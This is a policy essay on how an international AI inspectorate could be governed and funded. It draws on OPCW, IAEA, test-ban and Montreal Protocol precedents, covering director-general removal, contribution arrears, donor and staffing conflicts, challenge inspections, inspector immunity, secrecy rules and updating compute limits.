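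On 28 February 2002 the American ambassador to the OPCW criticised Bustani's management and asked him to resign. He refused. On 21 March the United States asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation by the end of the month. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion needed 28 votes, so it failed.

The United States then asked for a special session of the Conference, which needed the support of a third of the members. It accused Bustani of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damaging staff morale, and he answered the charges. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

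Abstentions had saved him in the Council, but they did not count in the Conference, where two-thirds of the votes cast was enough. The 48 votes were 87% of the votes cast, but they came from slightly less than half of the 98 states that voted or abstained.

Bustani told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The judges recorded this claim without ruling on it, but found that the Conference had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States, a major contributor. Bustani has also said that the real reason for his removal was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors while the United States was moving towards war. John Bolton, the State Department official who led the campaign against him, blamed bad management. Both explanations could be true, since a government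 that disliked his policy could also have had honest complaints about his work.

The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no power to hear the case, because a director-general was not an ordinary member of staff and the Conference had taken a political decision. The judges disagreed, holding that Bustani was the organisation's "foremost" official and that ending an official's appointment early was an administrative decision even if the reasons were political. They also held that he did not have to use the OPCW's internal appeals board first, because he had set up the appeals system himself and his successor would have made the final decision.

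On the substance, the judges found the Conference's reasons "extremely vague". The Conference had cited only a lack of confidence that put the organisation at risk. The judges held that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure, and that this protection would be worthless if members could end the term whenever they liked. They said grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the accused had put a defence to an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had had no such hearing.

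The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded him the salary he would have earned until May 2005, less any termination payments, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury and planned to give that money to the OPCW's work in developing countries.

The ruling compensated Bustani financially and repaired some of the harm to his reputation, and later directors-general can use its reasoning. It did not reinstate him. He had not asked to return, and the OPCW had appointed a successor about three months after dismissing him. The judgment came almost 15 months after the dismissal, too late to protect what he had been trying to do.

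The tribunal also could not punish the United States, because it hears claims against organisations, not states. The OPCW paid the damages from its members' money, including that of the seven states that had voted to keep its director-general. Damages of a few years' salary might not deter a government that wanted to remove the head of an AI inspectorate.

*Casenote*, an article on Bustani's case, points out that the head of an organisation is more than an employee. This is the best argument for giving members some power of removal, since a director-general whom most members distrust may be unable to do the job, even if he or she has done nothing wrong. But an accurate inspection report can also destroy that trust. *If Anyone Builds It* would let ten of its 15 council members recall the Director-General without giving grounds, which would repeat the weakness in Bustani's case.

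A better clause would limit removal to serious misconduct, incapacity or persistent failure to do the job. Members would have to put the charges in writing, and three independent judges would hear both sides within 60 days. If the judges found the charges proved, removal would still need the votes of two-thirds of all members, so abstaining would have the same effect as voting against removal. The director-general would stay in office during the hearing unless the judges ordered a suspension on full pay. A large contributor could still threaten to withhold its money.

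### When a large member does not pay

The UN's scale of contributions mainly reflects national income, with reductions for poorer countries. For 2025–2027 the United States must pay 22%, the maximum, and China about 20%. The minimum is 0.001%. If an AI organisation had an annual budget of $100 million and used the same scale, its smallest contributors would each owe $1,000.

| Who does not pay | Missing in one year | Left to spend | Missing after two years | Increase for the other members to fill the annual gap |
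|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $22 million | $78 million | $44 million | 28% |
| China | $20 million | $80 million | $40 million | 25% |
| Both | $42 million | $58 million | $84 million | 72% |

These figures assume that every UN member joins. If the members' UN shares added up to only 80%, the organisation would have to scale them up, as the OPCW does, and China's share would rise to 25%.

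If the AI organisation took away a member's vote only after the member owed two years' contributions, as the OPCW and the IAEA do, the United States could withhold $44 million before losing its vote. If it paid half its share each year, its debt would take four years to reach that limit.

The United States paid 22% of UNESCO's budget until 2011, when it stopped because UNESCO had admitted Palestine and American law forbids funding a UN agency that does so. By the time the United States lost its vote for non-payment in November 2013, UNESCO had cut programmes and frozen recruitment. Losing the vote did not make the United States pay, and it left the organisation at the end of 2018.

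A stricter rule could suspend a member's vote and council seat after one year of arrears, and charge interest. This would give a government that still wanted influence a reason to pay, but it would not deter one that was ready to leave. The organisation could not easily expel a large debtor either, because losing the United States or China would end inspections there. Under the IAEA's statute, a departing member must at least pay its contribution for the year in which it leaves.

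Lowering the ceiling would reduce the danger. If neither the United States nor China paid more than 15%, a refusal by both to pay would cost $30 million instead of $42 million. The other members would have to pay about 21% more in normal years, which many would resist, but the inspectorate would depend less on American and Chinese money. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets the council set both a floor and a ceiling for contributions.

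### Reserves, endowments and fees

The simplest protection is a reserve of $42 million, which would let the AI organisation survive one year without American or Chinese money. A 5% surcharge on everyone's contributions would take more than eight years to raise that much, so members should pay most of it when they join. The financial rules should also let the organisation keep unspent money. The UN generally has to credit such money back to its members, even when some have not paid.

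An endowment would last longer because the organisation would spend only the investment income. The IMF can use investment income for its running costs, but it built its endowment largely with profits from selling gold, which an AI organisation would not have. If the AI organisation's investments earned 4% a year after inflation, it would need an endowment of $2.5 billion to pay for the whole $100 million budget, or about $1 billion to replace the American and Chinese shares.

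If the inspectorate invested in ordinary share funds, strict inspections could reduce its own income, because these funds hold large stakes in the companies that build AI systems and chips. Government bonds would avoid this problem but usually earn less, and the United States could freeze any American bonds through sanctions.

Some organisations earn their own income. The IMF pays most of its administrative costs from fees and charges on its loans, according to Chatham House's *The IMF must keep pace with a changing world economy* (2025). The IAEA's statute lets it charge for materials and services but puts most inspection costs in the budget that members share. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that has chemical weapons must pay for checking their destruction, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. AI developers could similarly pay for the inspections their work makes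 necessary.

Industry fees would make the organisation depend on very few companies. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from fees, but it charges many drug companies. If three AI developers paid most of an inspectorate's fees, a long pause in training could cut its income just when it needed more inspectors. The organisation should therefore charge for operating computing power above a threshold, whether or not it has approved a training run. Governments should collect the money so that no developer can negotiate its own bill.

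The International Maritime Organization bases most of each member's contribution on the size of its merchant fleet, so Liberia and Panama pay more than many rich countries. If contributions to the AI organisation were based on AI computing power, the United States would probably provide more than half of the income, which would leave the organisation dependent on one country. Fees could pay for extra inspections or build up the reserve, but assessed contributions should cover the core staff.

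### Limits on donors

A donor can influence an organisation by paying late. In 2022 the UN Institute for Training and Research put an official on unpaid leave because the outside donor that funded his post had not transferred the money and there was no other source for his salary, according to the United Nations Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2025-UNAT-1513* (2025). A donor that funded an inspector's post could interrupt an investigation in the same way, without giving any instruction.

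The IAEA's statute puts voluntary contributions into a general fund, which the Board spends with the General Conference's approval, so donors have less control over what their money funds. The If Anyone Builds It draft would allow donations only for safety research and help for member states, so they could not fund inspections. The Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization may accept company donations and has no reported limit on one donor's share.

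An inspectorate should refuse money from AI developers, their main investors and foundations that they control. With a $100 million budget, it could limit any other donor to $2 million a year and all donations together to $10 million, so that it could lose its largest donor without a crisis. A public register should show who gave the money and what it paid for. These rules should also cover loaned staff and free computing, because a developer could otherwise supply the inspectors' equipment.

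### Recruiting from AI companies

Many of the people best able to inspect a frontier developer have worked for one. Excluding them would leave the organisation short of staff who could spot misleading test results. Public bodies can attract such people: Britain's AI Security Institute hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. But the institute belongs to a single government, and foreign governments would expect an international inspectorate to have stricter rules on such hires.

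The Chemical Weapons Convention requires efficient, competent and honest staff from as many regions as possible. The IAEA's statute does too, and it also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. Neither text mentions inspectors owning shares in the companies they inspect. This is a serious gap for AI, because an engineer who becomes an inspector may own AI company shares worth many times the salary. A tough report could lower the share price and cost the inspector several years' pay.

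New staff should sell any shares in AI developers and their main suppliers before they start. Some developers' shares do not trade publicly, and the holder may need the company's permission to sell. Putting these shares in a blind trust would not help, because the owner would still know what it held. The organisation should keep anyone who still holds such shares away from work on the company and its competitors until an independent buyer has bought the shares. All staff should also declare the holdings of their partners and dependent children.

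Inspectors hired from an AI developer should not inspect that company for at least two years. They could still train colleagues or explain how the company's systems work. A similar rule should apply when inspectors leave, because someone hoping for a job at a developer might inspect it less strictly. The OPCW normally limits staff to seven years' service, which brings in new knowledge but also means inspectors soon have to think about their next employer. An AI inspectorate could offer key specialists longer contracts. It could also pay departing inspectors part of their salary for a year and bar them from working during that time for any company they had inspected.

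Pay will be harder to settle. If the organisation agreed with the UN to offer employment terms similar to the UN's, it could not come close to matching what frontier developers offer their best engineers. Hiring 60 specialists at $500,000 each would cost $30 million, almost a third of the hypothetical budget. The organisation could instead hire perhaps 20 at that salary, for $10 million, and train the rest. Poorer members might object to paying an engineer more than their own ministers, but a cheap inspectorate would be a waste of money if it could not understand the models.

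Borrowing engineers from AI developers would cost less but create the worst conflict of interest, because the engineers would expect to return to those companies. Officials on loan from governments would have a similar conflict, even if they promised to take no instructions. The organisation should employ and pay its own inspectors, and use borrowed experts only for training and general research.

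### A scientific board without state representatives

Inspectors also need technical advice that the council has not negotiated. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Director-General appoints the members of its Scientific Advisory Board for their expertise, after consulting governments, which may suggest names. The members nonetheless serve as individuals. The Director-General can also set up temporary groups of experts on particular questions.

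An AI inspectorate should copy this advisory board model with two changes. A Director-General who appoints the board can fill it with allies, so an independent panel should choose the members for staggered fixed terms. The board should also be able to publish its advice, including disagreements among its members, without the council's permission, so that governments could still reject the advice but would have to do so publicly.

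Many leading AI researchers work for developers, advise them or own their shares. Barring everyone with past ties to a developer would exclude much of the field, but nobody who currently works for one or owns shares in one should have a vote on the board. Company scientists could give evidence in open sessions, or in closed sessions when the subject is a security flaw.

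## Access to AI developers, secrecy and changes to technical rules

A treaty can give an inspectorate money and independent staff, but it binds states, not companies. Inspectors can enter a developer's offices only if the law of the country where the developer operates requires it to admit them. That law also has to protect the developer's secrets and stay consistent with the treaty's technical limits as they change.

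### From the treaty to the company

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must ban people and companies on their territory from doing anything the Convention forbids to states, and must pass criminal laws to enforce the ban. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, those laws must also cover a member's citizens abroad, but need not cover its companies abroad. An AI treaty should require laws that cover both, because a developer can rent computers in another country.

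Each member also needs a national authority, an office that deals with the OPCW. National law must make companies report whatever this office needs for the country's declarations, according to an OPCW checklist for legislators. In India, officials were expected to collect data continuously from factories all over the country, according to the explanation of its law on Indian Kanoon. Far fewer companies develop frontier AI, so their reporting should be easier to organise.

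In the United States, inspectors need the national authority's permission to visit a site, according to Counsel Stack's *Authority to conduct inspections*. Wilfully refusing entry or obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal, according to the text on GovInfo. If a company still refuses, officials can ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine visit, the judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant once officials swear that the visit meets the legal conditions. If another country requested the inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires "probable cause", or good reason to believe that someone has broken the law.

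The Convention sets no such standard, so a request that satisfies the treaty could fail in an American court. An AI law could probably reduce this risk by making consent to inspection a condition of a licence to train frontier models.

### Declarations, routine inspections and inspections on request

A declaration is a government's own account of what it and its companies have. In a routine inspection, the organisation checks a declared site. A challenge inspection investigates a suspicion, and any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, whether or not the site has been declared.

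The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty would give each government 120 days to submit a register of its large groups of AI chips, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Each government would also report medium-sized training runs before they began, and supply all the training code and an estimate of the computing required. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, although the agency could extend this deadline. This rule protects developers from delays at the agency, but an understaffed agency might let runs go ahead without examining them.

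Routine inspections would provide most of the evidence. The inspectors could agree with each developer in advance which rooms, records and machines they would see, as the OPCW does in its facility agreements. Routine inspections would reveal little about a site that a government had not declared, so a treaty also needs challenge inspections.

### Who can stop an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead by default, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. The requesting state sends its reasons to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and gives the state to be inspected at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border.

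The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it takes 31 votes (three-quarters of all 41 members), and neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote.

The test-ban treaty has the opposite default, so an on-site inspection cannot begin unless at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it. Most other decisions of substance need two-thirds of all members, or 34 votes (CTBTO, 2023).

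| | Chemical challenge inspection | Test-ban on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Deciding vote | 31 to stop it | 30 to start it |
| Effect of an abstention | Helps the inspection go ahead | Helps to prevent it |
| Fewest members who can make sure it happens | 11, or 9 if both states in the dispute sit on the Council | 30 |
| Fewest members who can prevent it | 31 | 22 |

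A government that did not want to offend the United States or China could help block an inspection under the test-ban rule by abstaining, but under the chemical weapons rule it would have to vote openly against the inspection.

*If Anyone Builds It* is closer to the test-ban treaty, since a majority of its 15-member council would have to approve each challenge inspection. If the council adopted the chemical weapons rule instead, stopping an inspection would take 12 votes. The two states in the dispute could not vote, so any two of the other 13 members could ensure the inspection went ahead by withholding their votes.

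The chemical rule seems better for AI, but it would make harassment easier. China could repeatedly request inspections of American companies, and the United States could do the same to Chinese companies. The draft would limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the Council consider billing a state for an abusive request. A limit on how many requests each state could make would be fairer, because it would restrain the requesting state without shielding the accused state from other states' requests.

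The draft would also require the accused state to approve the inspectors, which could give it a second veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can object to people on the OPCW's list of inspectors, but not to members of a team once it has received notice of their visit. Under American law, the president must give great weight to any reasonable belief that an inspector would threaten national security or the country's "economic well-being", and courts cannot review the objection, according to GovInfo. Almost any engineer who had worked for a Chinese developer could be rejected on those grounds. An AI treaty should set a deadline for objections once states have seen the list, and limit how many names each state may reject.

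### The inspection nobody has requested

The OPCW has never held a challenge inspection, because no member has asked for one. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser must supply evidence, which could expose its spies or satellites. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim innocence. It might also request an inspection in return. Governments with doubts have mostly preferred to raise them privately.

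In Syria, states also had alternatives to a challenge inspection, including OPCW fact-finding teams that worked with the government's consent. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after the attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Russia would have struggled to find the 31 votes needed to stop it. But the inspectors would still have had to work in a war zone, with help from the government they were investigating.

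The power may still have deterred some governments from cheating, but there is little evidence either way because nobody has used it. After almost thirty years without a request, the first would look like a hostile act. An AI inspectorate could avoid this by choosing a few sites at random for short-notice visits every year, starting with its first. An unexpected visit would then not amount to an accusation, and inspectors and developers would have some practice before a real dispute.

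### The president's right to refuse

The American law lets the president refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security interests. Under the Convention, which has no such exception, each member "shall permit" a challenge inspection. Such a refusal would therefore be legal under American law but would breach the treaty.

Frontier developers are particularly likely to benefit from such an exception because several sell their models to armed forces or intelligence agencies. A president could plausibly describe almost any of their data centres as a security site. Other governments could then copy the exception, and the treaty would allow inspection only where governments did not object.

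The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a milder way to protect secrets. An inspected state may shield equipment and information that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to agree on other ways to establish the facts. An AI treaty could likewise let governments limit what inspectors see but not refuse a visit. Members should also have to pass national laws that contain no security exception before the treaty takes effect for them.

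American law also bars inspections from extending to research, patent, pricing or personnel data unless the Convention requires it, according to OpenJurist's *22 USC 6724*. Excluding research data makes sense in a chemical plant, but in an AI company those data may be the only record of how large a training run was. The AI treaty should therefore list the research records that inspectors may read, so that a national law with the same wording could not exclude them.

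### Protection for inspectors

OPCW inspectors on mission have full diplomatic immunities, unlike most of their colleagues. According to the OPCW, they are immune from criminal prosecution and most civil claims, and they remain protected while travelling through other countries. The relevant rules are printed in their UN travel document, so they can show them to border officials who don't know the Convention.

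For other work, the OPCW's model agreement for individual states protects staff and outside experts from arrest and from legal action over their official words and acts. A state that suspects someone of abusing these privileges must first consult the OPCW. If the state and the OPCW cannot agree, three arbitrators decide. The state may expel someone for abusing privileges outside official duties, but not for carrying out those duties.

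*Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición*, the Spanish version of a 2015 article, concludes that the OPCW protected its immunities with almost no legal conflicts. An AI inspectorate should expect more disputes, because the information its staff see could be worth billions to a competitor.

Immunity also makes it easier for an inspector to take secrets off site, which matters more at an AI developer than at a chemical plant. A small drive could hold the developer's most valuable files, and police and customs officers may not search an inspector's papers or equipment. Inspectors should therefore use computers that stay at the site, and take away only a written record that they and the developer have both checked. The developer could object to a passage but not delete it. The head of the inspectorate would decide whether to keep the passage after hearing both sides.

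### What inspectors may see and keep

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the Chemical Weapons Convention's secrecy rules. Inspectors may not record things they happen to see that are unrelated to compliance, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to it. Photographs and plans needed for one plant can be kept locked up there. Within the OPCW, staff see confidential information only if their work requires it, and a state gets at least 30 days' notice before anyone is cleared to see information about it.

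Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and their duty not to disclose what they learned at work also continues after that work ends. If a state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate promptly and discipline those responsible. In serious cases, the Director-General may waive their immunity so that a national court can try them.

A waiver achieves nothing unless some country's criminal law covers the leak. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW saw this problem, and one of its groups wanted members to study how their courts could hear such cases. An AI treaty should itself require every member to criminalize leaks by inspectors, whichever country's secrets they disclose.

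The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the organisation, but a company cannot recover its losses from the OPCW. An AI developer would probably not accept this. The arbitration and insurance that an AI body would need for other claims should also cover leaks, although insurance could not make a published model secret again.

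These rules would work differently for the three kinds of AI secret.

The lock-and-key rule suits model files well, because inspectors who test models at the developer's site rarely need a copy. The main exception is when inspectors have good reason to think the developer will not preserve evidence. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft would instead let the agency demand copies during and after any monitored training run, which would put many developers' models in one place and make it a very attractive target.

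An inspector checking the size of a training run needs to know how much computing it used, but not necessarily why the developer's method works so well. Sometimes the same code reveals both. In that case, two inspectors could read the code at the site and certify the total computing used, without taking a copy or describing the method in their report.

**Security flaws.** The OPCW's rule on unrelated information could do harm here. Suppose inspectors checking a training run discover that the model has found a flaw in software used by hospitals. Under the OPCW's rules, they could not record the flaw or warn the software's maker. An AI treaty needs an exception for urgent danger that requires the developer to warn the maker within 24 hours, and the inspectorate to do so if the developer does not. Neither should tell governments how to exploit the flaw before the maker has had time to repair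 it.

No set of rules can remove the risk entirely. Scher and colleagues list leaks through inspection among the drawbacks of their plan. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a trade-off between security and transparency, and suggests reducing it by building AI agents that refuse any instruction that would break a particular treaty. Governments might then need to monitor one another's use of agents less closely. But somebody would still have to check that the agents refused, and the idea would not help much with limits on training, which apply before an agent exists.

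### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have offered access without a treaty. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI. The clearest public step since then is the voluntary White House Accord, signed by both companies on 29 September, which also calls for an outside evaluator.

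Evaluators who work in a company every day can learn far more than inspectors who visit twice a year. They can watch a model change during training and ask engineers about an odd result the same day.

The value of outside evaluations of AI models depends on who chooses the evaluators, which models they see and whether they can publish bad news. As long as access is voluntary, the company can change these terms, and it has most reason to do so when the evaluators have found something serious. It can also make them sign a confidentiality agreement, in which case a foreign government would learn only what the company allowed.

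A treaty would make the offered access mandatory. The inspectorate would choose and pay the evaluators, and a company could not end their access during an investigation. The same terms would apply to every frontier developer, including those in China. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft would also cancel any contract term that stopped employees or contractors from reporting a suspected violation to the agency, and would require members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Anthropic or OpenAI could not provide either protection through a promise, because both depend on national law.

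Companies would have some reason to accept a treaty that required them to admit evaluators. A developer that admits evaluators when its competitors do not takes on costs and risks that they avoid, while a treaty would impose these on all of them. A developer that had promised access only to improve its reputation would probably object.

### Changing the rules

Negotiators can write rights of access that need no changes for decades, but any technical limits they set on AI could be out of date before the treaty takes effect.

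Formally amending the Chemical Weapons Convention is slow. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV Amendments*, a third of the members must first support holding a special conference. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment, with none against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it. A single government can therefore block a change by voting no, or delay it by voting yes and not ratifying.

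Technical changes to the annexes are easier to make. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and if it favours the change, members have another 90 days to object. If nobody does, the change normally takes effect 180 days later, roughly a year after the proposal. A single state can delay the change by objecting, which sends it to the Conference, but a two-thirds majority there can still approve it.

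The Convention excludes the rules on challenge inspections and the main protections for secrets from this faster route. An AI treaty should do the same, because governments will be more willing to let officials change a number in the technical rules if those officials cannot also change who may enter a laboratory.

Members have rarely used even the faster route to change the Convention's list of chemicals. They first changed the list in November 2019, according to China Daily, after proposals from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States and a separate one from Russia. The changes added nerve agents of the type used in Salisbury in March 2018, and took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

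Other treaties use tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as consent. Technical amendments to the main convention on safety at sea take effect unless more than a third of its members object, or members with at least half of the world's merchant shipping do. Members that object in time are not bound by the amendment. This exemption would be a serious weakness in an AI treaty, because the United States or China could use it to avoid a tighter limit.

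The Montreal Protocol is a better model. Its members can use an "adjustment" to speed up the reduction of a chemical that the protocol already covers. An adjustment binds every member, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notice. If consensus fails, it needs two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both developing and developed countries, but members have always agreed by consensus. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment that each state must ratify.

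### A limit that loses its value

Suppose that a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, as existing drafts do, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After three years, developers could get the same result with 27 times less computing:

10²⁴ ÷ 3³ = 3.7 × 10²²

A training run at the old limit would then achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the original efficiency, so a developer could legally build what the treaty was meant to prevent.

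The method of changing the limit would affect how much progress occurs before a new limit takes effect. The last column shows how many times further a permitted run would go by then.

| Method | Delay | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment | Four years, for example | 81 times |
| Tacit acceptance, as in the safety at sea convention | At least 18 months in normal cases | 5.2 times |
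| Technical change, as in the chemical annexes | About a year | 3 times |
| Adjustment, as in the Montreal Protocol | Six months after notice | 1.7 times |
| Emergency order, as in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft | None | None |

The rate of three times a year is very uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. After three years, matching the original run would take 1.7 × 10²³ operations if the halving time is 14 months, but 6.8 × 10²¹ if it is five months, which is below the level at which the existing drafts require any report. The estimate is also based on past models, and a limit on training does not capture improvements from running a finished model for longer on each question.

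The treaty should not lower the limit by a fixed factor every year, because this would soon ban harmless research if progress were slower than expected. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, the agency could test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits needed revision. Technical staff could publish the results every six months and propose a new limit, which members would adopt as a binding adjustment.

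The treaty could also copy the draft's 30-day emergency power, but it should not let the head of the inspectorate lower a limit by more than a factor of three. Raising a limit should take longer and need more votes than lowering one, because members can correct an unnecessary delay but cannot withdraw a model once its files are public.

A new international limit would still have to become national law before it bound a company. In 2006 a US appeals court held that some later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members on exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce. But Congress had ordered the environmental regulator to speed up its own timetable if the protocol's main schedules became stricter. A law on frontier AI could likewise order the national regulator to apply each new limit within 30 days, so that developers could not keep using the old one until Congress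 voted again.
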